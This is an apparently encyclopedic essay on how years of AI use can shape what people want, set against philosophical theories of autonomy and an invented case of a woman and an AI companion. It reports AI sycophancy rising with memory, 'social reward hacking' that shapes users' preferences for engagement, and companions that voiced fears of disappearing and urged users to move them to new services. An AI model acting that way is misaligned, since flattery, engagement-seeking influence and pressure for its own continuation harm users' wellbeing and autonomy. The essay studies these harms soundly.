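# Gradual preference shaping by AI and adaptive preferences

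## What it means for long AI use to shape what a person wants

Preference shaping by artificial intelligence is a change in what a person wants that an AI system helps to cause, whether or not anyone intended it. People now talk to the same chatbot for years about work, health, money and love, and what they want can gradually change. Philosophers of autonomy, who study what it takes for people to govern their own lives, have long asked when a want formed under outside influence still belongs to the person who has it. Well before chatbots, philosophers also debated the related problem of *adaptive preferences*, which people have because their options are few and not because of the merits of what they prefer.

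### Wants, beliefs and single choices

A *preference* here is a lasting disposition to want or value one thing over another. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) class preferences as mental states about how the world ought to be, whereas beliefs are about how it is.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot which of two trains reaches the coast sooner, and the answer makes him switch trains. He has a new belief about which train is faster, but he still wants to arrive early, as he did before he asked. Now suppose he plans his holidays with the chatbot for several years, its suggestions emphasize the pleasures of slow journeys, and he comes to love the slow train for its own sake, a change that no fact about timetables explains.

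Information can still play a part in the deeper sort of change. Someone who learns that a friend betrayed her may lose her taste for company altogether. If her earlier wants, together with the news, would justify the new want, she has changed her mind about the facts. Otherwise, the news has altered something more basic in her. Correcting a false belief should undo a want that rested on it, but there is no such reason to expect a correction to undo the deeper change.

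Manipulating a single choice is also different from changing what a person wants. A countdown clock on a website can rush a shopper into buying a subscription she regrets the next morning, without changing her preferences. Preferences can also shift well before behaviour does. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a comment on the draft of the European Union's AI law, criticised the text for covering only distortions of behaviour, because a system that altered people's preferences without immediately affecting what they did might escape the rules.

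But choosing something can also change what a person wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and the rejected option less. This effect appears most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. Many small prompts from an AI to stay for another ten minutes could therefore add up to a lasting change in what a person wants that no single prompt would have produced.

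Kanwal and Tran also sort preferences into layers, rising from immediate wants to practical goals, then commitments tied to identity, and finally abstract values. Someone who opens a companion app on a dull evening is acting on an immediate want, but if she stops thinking that her life needs friends in it, her preferences have changed in the upper layers. Most of the argument about ownership concerns changes in those layers.

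The term "preference shaping" does not imply harm. Parents, schools and public health campaigns all try to change what people want, and Kanwal and Tran trace the practice to Aristotle, who held that moral education should form desire through habit. They describe deliberate shaping in medicine and public health as a necessary response to distorted preferences. This assumes there is some way to tell a distorted preference from a sound one, which is disputed.

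### What years of use add

Memory lets an AI's influence on a user carry over from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes how ChatGPT writes memories from past chats in the background, without waiting for the user to ask. The first version of the feature, released in April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. OpenAI built the new system for "hundreds of millions of users and multi-year time horizons". A user who once mentioned that she was vegetarian should now get vegetarian meal plans months later. She can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI's help page says the summary may not include every detail or source that memory can draw on. Claude and Gemini also carry memory between sessions, according to *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when language models should forget old memories.

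Models differ in how they use this knowledge. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American college students use a study chatbot for two weeks, for an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without each student's history, and used another language model to judge the answers for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user even when that makes the answer less accurate or the advice worse. With a memory profile of the student, overly agreeable advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so memory does not have to make a model more agreeable. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after synthetic conversations unrelated to the student, so not every such rise comes from knowledge of the user.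 The study measured how models answer, not whether people's wants change in response, and these models have since had successors.

Personalisation might also keep a person's preferences from changing. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalised systems but concedes that one that satisfies current preferences too perfectly may remove the friction that leads people to revise them.

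Friends also remember and adapt, but chatbots are trained on the ratings of millions of strangers. OpenAI reported that an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. Such training changes the model that everyone uses, so it can affect a person whom nobody has singled out. Developers typically collect ratings on single interactions, and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) points out that this is when an AI that seeks a relationship appeals most. These ratings don't measure how users will feel after years of warm replies.

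The user and the AI system also influence each other, and *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how. *Alignment* is the work of getting AI systems to do reliably what they ought to do. Conventionally, developers specify or demonstrate human goals for the system to learn, then check its behaviour against people's feedback and correct it. This process assumes that the goals are stable and that they formed outside the interaction. Kirk and colleagues argue that neither assumption holds in a long relationship, because the system's behaviour affects both what the user wants and how she perceives and judges that behaviour, and therefore the feedback she gives. Alignment then has what they call "a non-stationary target". *Socioaffective alignment* is their name for aligning a system with human goals while taking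 this mutual influence into account.

For example, a user might at first rate blunt advice highly, then come to like soothing replies after a year of receiving them, and rate them higher than she used to. Anyone who reads her later ratings without knowing this history will conclude that she had always wanted soothing replies.

Kirk and colleagues connect this to *reward hacking*, in which an AI system raises its score in a way its designers never wanted, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean. In *social* reward hacking, the system uses social cues to shape the user's preferences and perceptions, which brings it longer conversations or better ratings but harms the user's long-term well-being. They suspect that the problem may be worst when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can recognise an open threat and guard against it.

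They also name three features that make repeated exchanges feel like a relationship: each side's behaviour affects the other's outcomes, neither side is replaceable, and past exchanges carry over into later ones. When they wrote, most chatbot sessions still started afresh, and they predicted that interactions would tend towards relationships. The memory systems of 2026 have since supplied much of the missing continuity. Their article is conceptual and doesn't measure how many users change or by how much, and they concede that legitimate preference change is hard to distinguish from undue influence in practice.

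Steady use of an AI is weaker evidence of a steady want than companies and users naturally assume. Media researchers describe *reinforcing spirals*, in which people pick content that suits their interests, and the content alters those interests and so guides the next pick. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends the idea to assistants, where a user's next prompt may partly reflect earlier replies. Spirals do not always escalate, since other experiences can weaken them. Four years of daily conversation could reflect a want that was there from the start, one that the conversations produced, or some of each. Direct evidence over such periods is scarce. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found effects after three weeks but leaves open whether they grow over months or years.

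### Ownership, welfare and deference

People who disagree about a changed preference often confuse whether it is the person's own with whether satisfying it is good for her and whether other people should defer to it.

A preference has *ownership* when it counts as the person's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025), freedom concerns the ability to act, while autonomy concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires that move a person to act. A woman may be free to call her friends but have no wish to, and her freedom does not settle whether that lack of a wish is her own.

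Whether a desire is a person's own is a separate question from whether it is good for him. A mountaineer's passion can be entirely his own and still lead to the loss of his fingers. If a hypnotist secretly makes a man love vegetables, the man will probably live longer, though the love is hardly his doing.

As Franklin and colleagues note, writers in many fields hold that serving a person's interest means respecting the preferences she would have after rational reflection, with full information, no pressure and enough time. But someone might feel that her true wishes come out in the heat of the moment and that calm reflection suppresses them. Franklin and colleagues conclude that the definition of idealised preferences depends on the person's *meta-preferences*, her preferences about her own preferences and how they may change. If so, a judgement about what is good for her depends partly on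 a judgement about which preferences are really hers, and an AI developer cannot avoid the second by promising to consider only the first.

Deference concerns what others may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, the status of an adult who can answer for herself, from an ideal of complete authenticity that few if any people achieve. Basic autonomy protects a person from unchecked paternalism, and she keeps it even when she cannot control one of her desires, as some smokers cannot control their desire to smoke. So a woman's friends could correctly decide that one of her preferences is not her own and still have no right to take away her phone.

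The appropriate response also depends on who is responding. A friend may argue with her, a therapist may ask questions, and a company may change how it trains its models, which interferes with her much less than confiscation would. Changes by a company can still hurt users. Kirk and colleagues cite users of companion apps who reported heartbreak when a company changed its content policies.

### An invented case

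In an invented case, Nora is in her late thirties and wants close friends. She starts to use an AI companion, an app that plays the part of a friend and remembers their conversations. At first she talks to it about people she hopes to know better. Over four years she talks about them less, and she comes to prefer the companion's company to that of friends. She says she is content. She knows the companion is software, and nobody has told her anything untrue about it or about friendship. There was no turning point, such as an evening when the app talked her out of a party.

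The case has three variants, which differ in how the change came about.

- **Variant A.** Nora had few people to befriend. She lives in a remote town and works nights, and her attempts to meet people came to nothing. The developer did not train the companion to prolong her use of it.
- **Variant B.** Plenty of possible friends live nearby. The developer trained the companion on user ratings that favoured longer use, and its replies make staying pleasant and leaving slightly hard. Nobody at the company meant to change what users want, and Nora knows nothing about the training.
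- **Variant C.** Possible friends live nearby, and the companion has no such training. In the first year Nora decides that longing for close friends is making her miserable. She resolves to want them less, and uses the companion to bring that about, knowing what she is doing.

Variant B only loosely resembles the 2025 ChatGPT update, in which the added signal recorded approval of replies rather than hours of use. It also doesn't fit well into familiar categories. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) contrasts self-development, in which a person starts a change in her own preferences through knowledge or experience, with manipulation, in which someone else deliberately changes them without her permission. Variant C is close to self-development. Variant B isn't self-development, because Nora didn't start the change. She didn't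 permit it either, but nobody intended it, so it isn't manipulation by that definition.

Real cases will combine these variants. Kirk and colleagues report that loneliness often comes before a strong attachment to an AI, so a person with few people to befriend may well be using a system whose training favoured long sessions. Considering the causes separately lets us see which of them, if any, affects whether a want is the person's own.

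Philosophers have given five main answers to whether Nora's preference is her own. On the endorsement view, it is hers if, on reflection, she now approves of having it. On the historical view, it is hers if she would accept how it formed once she knew about it. On a third view, from the literature on adaptive preferences, it is not hers if her wants adjusted to limited options through a process hidden from her. On a fourth, approval and history are not enough, because ownership also depends on what she prefers or on the social conditions in which she came to prefer it. On the fifth, a preference that grew out of life with an AI can be ordinary growth, as much her own as one she picked up from a teacher or a friend, because other people and circumstances shape everyone's wants.

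## The view that present endorsement makes a preference one's own

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this view its best-known form in a 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He began by noticing that people have wants about their own wants.

### Wants about wants

A father keeps reaching for his phone while his daughter tells him about her day at school. He wants to look at the phone, and he also wants to hear her. These are *first-order* desires, which are desires to do or have something. He also wishes the phone attracted him less. This is a *second-order* desire, a desire about which desires to have or act on. If he wants his desire to hear his daughter to be the one he acts on, he has what Frankfurt called a *second-order volition*. Not all second-order desires are volitions. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving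 in order to understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug.

Frankfurt then compared three addicts. The unwilling addict hates his craving and acts against his will when he gives in to it. The *wanton* has the same craving but doesn't care whether he acts on it. The willing addict approves of his craving and would try to bring it back if it faded. Scanlon, in *Reasons and Passions*, explains that the willing addict acts freely when he takes the drug and is responsible for taking it, yet lacks free will. It is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is the one he wants to act on, since he would have taken the drug anyway. So a desire can be a person's own even if she could not get rid of it, and an AI user who approves of a habit she couldn't break may be in this position.

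Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, developed a similar but more demanding account. In his early version, an autonomous person identifies with her desires and has *procedural independence*, meaning that nobody has used manipulation or deception to make her identify with them. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he dropped the identification requirement and defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values. He kept procedural independence, so on his account, unlike Frankfurt's, whether a person is autonomous depends partly on her past.

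### Why the past might not matter

The best argument for Frankfurt's position is that nobody chooses her upbringing, so if a preference had to be chosen to be one's own, nobody would own any preferences. A woman may love the cello because her parents gave her one when she was five. If that love had to come from her own choice to be hers, the choice would have to express an earlier want, which would need an earlier choice behind it, and so on back to infancy, when she chose nothing.

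Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, held that a person becomes responsible for her character by *taking* responsibility for it. She does this when she identifies with some of her attitudes, whether or not she caused them. "What counts is our current effort to define and to manage ourselves," he wrote. He rejected Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they partly caused them.

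He also argued that a person can cause a desire without owning it. Suppose a man became a gambler through years of betting, but now renounces the urge and struggles to keep it from affecting what he does. The man is still to blame for producing the urge, but if the urge overcomes him, he acts against his will. Causing a desire is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for owning it.

Identification in this sense requires very little. Frankfurt treated it as the default, so familiar that people rarely notice it, and he allowed that they may consent to their attitudes in "weary resignation" as well as with approval. A desire stops being a person's own when she rejects it. If a loving father has a sudden urge to kill his son and recoils from it, then on Frankfurt's account he doesn't really want to kill his son, and the urge gives him no reason to do so.

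A stricter version of the view would require full endorsement, meaning that the person approves, on reflection, of having the preference. The two versions differ on anyone who has stopped resisting a preference without coming to approve of it.

Either version makes the person herself the final authority on what she really wants, so nobody has to go through four years of chat logs to find out.

### Systems that cannot see what people want to want

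Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, applies Frankfurt's idea to recommender systems, the algorithms that decide which posts, videos or songs a user sees next. He treats authenticity as having several dimensions and examines two. A person has *volitional alignment* when the desires she acts on are ones she reflectively endorses. She has *self-understanding* when she knows which desires she endorses, or knows enough about herself to work it out. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She lacks volitional alignment every day she goes to the office, and she may not realise it until a colleague asks her a question.

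Brown argues that recommenders work against alignment because they learn mainly from behaviour. Suppose someone skips one video and spends twelve seconds on the next. He may have enjoyed it, hated it, or not been watching at all. He may also think such videos a waste of time and have stopped only because this one was eye-catching. The system records the same twelve seconds in each case. A simplified scoring formula that Brown quotes counts a predicted share ten times as much as a predicted like and subtracts points for clickbait, but it has no term for whether the user wants to be someone who watches such things.

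The system does not necessarily frustrate everyone's second-order desires. A man who loves celebrity gossip and is glad that he does will get what he wants to want. Brown's better evidence that the system frustrates many people's second-order desires comes from an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who offered people limits on their own screen time that they could not easily override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% of participants set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, so they wanted to scroll but also wanted something to stop them. Over 12 weeks, the experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

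Recommenders can also help people understand themselves. Brown cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". The suggestions prompted her to think about her sexuality, and she came to her own conclusion.

But a user who misreads the suggestions can act on a mistaken belief about herself. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who is shown posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative Muslim woman, and she cuts down contact with her conservative relatives to overcome a trait she doesn't have.

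Brown's remedies follow from the two dimensions. For alignment, platforms could ask users what they would like to see, let them choose among feeds run by outside organisations, or replace the feed with a system that users instruct in conversation. For self-understanding, recommenders should explain their suggestions, including what "users like you" means. Brown admits that many people ignore the controls they already have, and that engineers cannot yet explain the most sophisticated systems well. The remedies can also conflict. If House had controlled her feeds completely, she would probably never have asked for the playlist that started her thinking. To resolve this, Brown suggests that the system tell users which groups it has matched them with and ask whether they want more of the same.

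A user can tell a chatbot that she wants to spend less time online, which she cannot tell the recommender Brown describes. But the chatbot can also help form the second-order desires it later asks about. Brown considers this sort of influence valuable when it comes from people. For example, if he explains to his partner that she would make a great manager, she may come to want to be one. His argument about recommenders mostly concerns systems that fail to serve what people endorse, and a companion chatbot that changes what they endorse is a harder case for the view.

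### What people in AI relationships say

Some people explicitly endorse their attachment to an AI. Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendisAI, a Reddit forum for people with romantic AI companions. They also analysed 43 survey responses and interviewed 13 people, recruiting through several such communities.

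None of the interviewees had set out to find romance. They had started with job applications, advice about work, or writing, and the relationship developed from there. Of the survey respondents, 23.3% had intended from the start to form a relationship. Satisfaction was high, averaging 18 out of 21 on four questions adapted from research on couples.

One interviewee, a practising family therapist, said she could love her companion "even knowing that he's not human and he doesn't love me back", and called this logical. When another woman's husband asked her to end her AI relationship, she told him that she loved the companion in a different way and that "it doesn't take away from you".

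Many people also worked hard to keep their companions. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 and the companions' manner changed, users copied long memory files and instructions to other services, hoping to restore the companions they had known. Frankfurt's willing addict would do much the same if his craving began to fade. Such effort is better evidence of endorsement than a high satisfaction score.

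Such a sample probably misses people who tried an AI relationship and ended it, since they are unlikely to be reading forums for those who stayed. The researchers discarded most of the survey's 502 responses as spam or poor quality, leaving 43 people, 79.1% of whom were women. Lee and colleagues say they did not intend the survey results to generalise. Outsiders also troll forum members, which may lead some members to express more commitment than they feel.

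The survey asked people whether they were happy with the relationship but not whether they wanted to want it, so even a perfect sample would leave the second question unanswered. The researchers also did not know what participants had wanted before they met their companions.

The interviews also give some reason to ask whether the companions helped produce the endorsement. Participants described companions that were reluctant to end conversations or voiced fears of disappearing, and the researchers report that such expressions of vulnerability often strengthened the bond. Many said their companions seemed to encourage the move to a new service. The companions' behavior may therefore have contributed to participants' efforts to save them.

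### Where the approving stops

The oldest objection to Frankfurt's view is that it seems to need an endless series of approvals. Suppose the father at the dinner table approves of his wish to listen to his daughter. His approval is another desire, and he might doubt it if he suspects that he mainly wants to look like a good father. A third-order desire then seems necessary to settle whether the second-order desire is his, and a fourth-order desire to settle whether the third is his.

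In 1971 Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing himself decisively to a first-order desire. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that simply refusing to go any higher is arbitrary. Frankfurt largely accepted the objection. According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, he conceded that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

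He tried again in 1987, in *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, with a comparison to someone checking a sum. She adds up a column of figures, gets the same answer twice and stops. She could keep checking for ever, but stopping is not arbitrary, because she is confident that further checks would agree. In the same way, a person is *wholehearted* about a desire when she has made up her mind about it and has no remaining conflict over where she stands. In the 1990s Frankfurt explained wholeheartedness as a kind of satisfaction, in which a person considers her own state and has no inclination to change it.

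This deals with the regress, as Peeters accepts, though he argues that neither wholeheartedness nor satisfaction gives sufficient grounds for being a person. The later account also gives Frankfurt an answer to another of Watson's complaints. Watson (1982) wrote in *Free Will* that higher-order desires are "simply further desires", with no special authority over the rest. On the later account, their authority comes from the absence of conflict rather than from their rank.

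A drawback of this view is that very little can be enough to satisfy someone. A man on heavy sedatives has no inclination to change anything. Frankfurt can exclude him because his calm doesn't come from considering his own state, but it is harder to exclude someone who has considered it and is worn out.

Marilyn Friedman, a feminist philosopher, attacked the assumption that a person's higher-order attitudes are more truly hers than her lower-order ones. Her 1986 essay *Autonomy and the Split-Level Self* discusses a wife raised to believe that a good wife defers to her husband. She approves of her wish to obey him and disapproves of the frustration she keeps feeling. On Frankfurt's 1971 account, her wish to obey is her own and her frustration is not. Friedman thought the frustration could easily be what expresses the woman's own wants, while her approval repeats what others taught her.

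This objection seems right against Frankfurt's 1971 account. His later account does better, because a wife who is still frustrated is not wholehearted, so her approval doesn't settle whether the obedience is her own. But suppose her frustration fades after twenty years. She is now wholehearted, so Frankfurt must say that the obedience is hers, even though neither her marriage nor her reasons for obeying have improved. She has only stopped feeling frustrated. Someone who used to feel a pang when she turned down an invitation, and no longer does, may have changed in the same way.

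### When the influence produces the approval

Watson also asked about the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people from birth to love their place in it. They might well want to have exactly the desires they have. He added that this problem applied equally to his own theory, which rests on a person's judgements about what is valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general worry that manipulation or oppression can taint a person's reflective judgements just as much as her everyday decisions.

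Frankfurt can only reply that this makes no difference. If someone wholeheartedly endorses a desire, it is hers, and how she came to endorse it is just "the story of how we came to be" in our present situation.

That reply draws too strong a conclusion from the argument about upbringing. The argument shows that a want can be a person's own even if she did not choose its origin, but it leaves open whether some origins prevent a want from being her own. Parents who give a child a cello may also teach her to ask whether she enjoys playing it. A conditioning programme that made her love the cello and left her unable to doubt that love would be a different sort of cause, even though she chose neither the programme nor her upbringing.

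Frankfurt's comparison of reflection to checking a sum helps show the difference. Repeating a sum is a good test if the checks are independent. If a woman does every check on the same faulty calculator, the answers will agree, and she'll be confident for no good reason. Similarly, reflection is a good test of a want when whatever produced the want hasn't also changed the standards she judges it by. The father can judge the pull of his phone by his beliefs about being a parent, which didn't come from the phone.

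A companion that discusses friendship with someone every evening could affect both her wants and the standards by which she judges them. Lee and colleagues report that a few participants credited their companions with major changes of belief, including one who had left her religion. That change may have been for the better, but it suggests that a companion can influence the convictions people use to decide what to approve of. Choice-blindness experiments, in which people defend choices they never made, add some reason to doubt that a person would always notice such influence. Proposals to make endorsement a formal constraint on AI systems face the same difficulty, since a system could meet the constraint by changing what people endorse.

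So the regress is no longer an objection to the view, and Friedman's objection applies only where the inner conflict has disappeared. The objection from manufactured approval still applies unless one accepts Frankfurt's answer about Huxley's citizens. Dworkin, and later John Christman in more detail, added conditions on how the endorsement came about, but then present endorsement alone no longer makes a preference one's own.

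### Nora's endorsement

Nora says she is content, but that doesn't settle whether she endorses her preference. A person can be content with her evenings and still wish she wanted friends. On this view, someone has to ask Nora whether she endorses her preference, or she has to ask herself.

Suppose that in variant A, where she had few people to befriend, she answers that she would have liked a different life but has stopped minding. The preference is hers on Frankfurt's generous version, because she no longer resists it, but not on the stricter version, because she has never come to approve of it. If she does approve, it is hers on both versions, and the remote town and the night shifts are irrelevant.

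In variant B, where ratings trained the companion to favour longer use, Nora also owns her preference if she approves of it, even if those four years produced her approval. She may resemble the willing addict, who approves of a desire that would have moved him anyway. If instead she wishes she could close the app but can't, she resembles the unwilling addict, and the preference is not hers. Her ignorance of the training doesn't affect either verdict. The company may still have wronged her, since a person can own a preference that someone else was wrong to give her.

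On this view, Nora's preference in Variant C is her own only if she endorses it now. Variant C looks like the easiest case because she decided in the first year to want friends less and then brought it about, but that decision is also in the past. If she now regrets it and tries to recover her old longing, the preference she deliberately gave herself is no longer her own. If she still stands by it, it is hers for the same reason as in the other two variants.

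If Nora approves, the verdict is therefore the same in all three variants. The view depends on the claim that a person's present standpoint has authority over her wants, however she came to have it. That claim is hardest to defend in Variant B, where the companion she is judging may have done much to shape her standpoint.

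## The view that a preference is one's own if one would accept how it was formed

Like Frankfurt, the American political philosopher John Christman assumed that a person is the judge of which wants are her own. But Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, asked whether she would accept how she came to have a want, whereas Frankfurt asked whether she approves of it now. If the man whom a hypnotist secretly makes fond of vegetables is delighted with his new taste, then on Frankfurt's view it is his own. The taste still fails Christman's test if the man would have resisted the hypnosis had he known about it.

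Christman agreed that outside influences explain everyone's values, so he needed a way to tell which influences matter. He pointed out that hypnosis changes what a person prefers to do without stopping them from doing anything. A theory that defines freedom only as the absence of obstacles therefore can't account for it.

### The three conditions of 1991

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's conditions in full before criticising them. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire, which here amounts to owning it, if:

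1. she did not resist the desire's development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted it if she had attended;
2. her lack of resistance did not, or would not, come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The first condition can be met in two ways. A woman who takes up running with a neighbour meets it if she notices that she is getting keen on running and does nothing to stop this. Most people don't watch their tastes change, so she also meets it if she didn't notice but wouldn't have resisted the change if she had. She doesn't have to approve of the change in either case.

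The second condition deals with people whose conditioning taught them not to resist. Killmister's *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* lists Christman's examples of inhibiting factors, which include uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs and the lack of a minimal education. Christman also mentions manipulation, but Killmister complains that he doesn't explain what counts as manipulation. Christman uses this condition to stop the regress of approvals that troubled Frankfurt, since a person doesn't have to approve of her own approval as long as nothing was disabling her reflection.

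To be minimally rational, a person must not hold beliefs that plainly contradict each other, and her preferences must be *transitive*. If she prefers walking to cycling and cycling to driving, she must also prefer walking to driving. Christman kept this standard low because, he argued, autonomy would no longer depend on a person's own judgement if she needed objectively good reasons for her desires. The ban on self-deception excludes, for example, a heavy drinker who tells himself that he came to love wine by studying vineyards when he started drinking after his divorce.

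Christman did not rule out any method of forming desires. He wrote that whatever process a critic names, he can imagine someone who would want her choices formed that way. A woman who pays a hypnotist to make her like vegetables would pass his test. Killmister finds this hard to reconcile with the second condition, since drugs and rage seem to count against autonomy whatever the person thinks of them. But the two are consistent if the second condition concerns the person's state when she judges how her desire arose, and not the way it arose. The hypnotist may then give the woman a taste for vegetables, as long as he doesn't also control whether she objects to getting it through hypnosis.

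### From resistance to alienation

In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) admitted that people can judge a trait very differently from how they judge its development. In an example like his, a woman loves playing the piano but hates her teacher's methods. If she would have resisted the lessons, the 1991 test seems to imply that her love of the piano isn't her own, which is hard to believe. Christman also admitted that a test about what someone would have done can depend on irrelevant accidents.

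In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman later asks whether the person would feel deeply alienated from the trait if she reflected on it in light of how it developed, rather than whether she would accept the process. One of his examples is a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to her cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question. But someone who thinks her upbringing was too restrictive can still be autonomous if she accepts the way she turned out.

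Alienation in this sense is a strong reaction. The person feels bad about the trait, acts on it half-heartedly, and experiences it as an outside constraint that she wants to reject and change. People who regard their inner conflicts with some irony are not alienated, so Christman requires less than Frankfurt's wholeheartedness. He also requires that a person be able to change the traits she does feel alienated from.

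The test is hypothetical, and being able to reflect isn't enough to pass it. Christman says that someone who could examine her desires but never does, and who would reject some of them if she did, is not autonomous while she "continues blithely to act" on them. A contented person can therefore fail the test without knowing it, which couldn't happen if the test were only whether she has wholeheartedly endorsed what she wants.

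*Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes the fullest version, from Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*. Besides some general competence, it requires that the person would not be alienated from a value if she reflected critically on it in light of the historical processes that produced it, "adequately described". The reflection must be sustained over a variety of conditions, and distorting factors must not constrain it. Being alienated from a value now means feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of her own life.

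Quante objects that Christman wavers over whether any alienation disqualifies a value or only *deep* alienation. If it must be deep, the test is too weak, because it excludes almost nothing except cases of serious inner division. But if any alienation is enough, the test is as demanding as the view Christman wanted to replace. The difference would matter for someone who felt uneasy for a week after learning where a preference came from, then carried on as before. On the more natural reading, the preference is still her own, since Christman repeatedly describes alienation as a wish to repudiate the trait.

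### Mele's addict and Mele's philosophers

Alfred Mele, another American philosopher, objected in 1993 that a person can choose a desire freely and then lose control of it. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) retells his example, in which Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience certain effects directly. She succeeds, but later becomes convinced that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised. She judges it best to get rid of the craving, but she can't.

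Alice didn't resist her craving as it developed, and she was thinking clearly at the time. By Christman's 1991 conditions the craving is hers, and it always will be, because her past won't change. Mele thought she plainly no longer governed it. He proposed adding the condition that someone who cannot shed a desire possesses it autonomously only if she doesn't rationally judge it best to shed it. Christman wrote to Mele that he wanted his rationality condition to cover the present as well as the past.

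Weimer thinks Mele's added condition is still too weak. He imagines another addict, who has the willpower to quit if she judges it best, but whose addiction keeps her from considering whether to quit, so she is as stuck as Alice. Weimer concludes that a person must also be able to recognise when new information gives her reason to reconsider what she wants. An app that filled all of someone's free time could have a milder version of this effect, even if they were capable of deleting it.

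Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents* describes a case that Killmister recounts in full. Ann is a philosopher who works very long hours and has no other interests. Her colleague Beth likes a rounded life and limits the time she gives to philosophy. The dean would like Beth to be more like Ann, so he has someone secretly manipulate Beth's brain, which gives her exactly Ann's values. Beth now works as long and as enthusiastically as Ann does, yet only Ann's devotion to philosophy seems to be her own.

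Mele's explanation is that the procedure *bypassed* Beth's capacities for control over her mental life, including her abilities to assess and revise her values and to adopt values after informed reflection. On his account, a person is compelled to have a value when it came about through such bypassing, she is practically unable to shed it, she did not arrange the bypassing herself, and she has never had other attitudes that would support the value. Attitudes instilled in the same way do not count as support.

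Beth's case is also a problem for Christman's revised test. Weimer argues that the test will have difficulty telling psychological twins apart, because a person's present psychology determines how she would react to her history. If the new Beth learned what the dean had done, she might be delighted, since she now writes so much philosophy. Christman could call the procedure a distorting factor, but it need not have damaged her thinking. The 1991 test handles her case better, because the old Beth would have resisted the procedure if she had known about it.

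Mele's account has its own difficulty with childhood. Young children have not yet developed the capacities for control, so on his account whatever adults instil in them bypasses those capacities. Many adults could not shed their love for their parents or their respect for evidence, and Killmister argues that Mele must count such attitudes as compelled. Since self-control relies on respect for evidence, his account would disqualify the ability it is meant to protect. This is a serious objection to the account as a general theory, but it matters less for someone who starts to use an AI companion in her late thirties, with those capacities fully developed.

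Like Frankfurt, Talbert (2009) denies that history matters, though his claim is about blame. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* discusses another of Mele's cases, in which covert manipulation turns a woman into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then injures someone out of malice, it is appropriate to blame her because her act expresses ill will, wherever that ill will came from. He may be right about blame, but this doesn't settle whether the malice is her own. Her victim cares about how she regards him, but a friend wondering whether to help her recover her former self would also need to know what she used to be like.

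### What a conversation can bypass

Nora reads the companion's messages, disagrees with some of them, and can put down her phone. Nobody operates on her brain. If the companion argued that friends are more trouble than they are worth, and she agreed after weighing the argument, she would be using the capacities that the dean's procedure bypassed.

But Nora may never get to judge much of what changes her, because a conversation can engage her judgement on one subject while bypassing it on another. A man who argues about politics with a Scottish colleague every lunchtime might pick up a trace of the colleague's accent after some years, even though he was thinking hard about politics the whole time. Similarly, Nora could spend an evening thinking carefully about a quarrel at work while the ease of the conversation left her slightly less inclined to ring anyone.

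Human friends influence one another like this all the time, so bypassing cannot be enough to disqualify a preference. On Mele's account, the person must also be stuck with the value, and none of her other attitudes can support it. Nora isn't stuck if she could join a choir and find that her wish for company came back. She also wanted company long before she had the app, and if she liked company that was easy and always available, she already had a reason to favour the app.

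On Mele's account, slow shaping through conversation will rarely count as compulsion. The resulting preference may still not be the person's own because, as Weimer points out, Mele describes one way in which a value can fail to be someone's own, and there may be others.

### A thousand small steps

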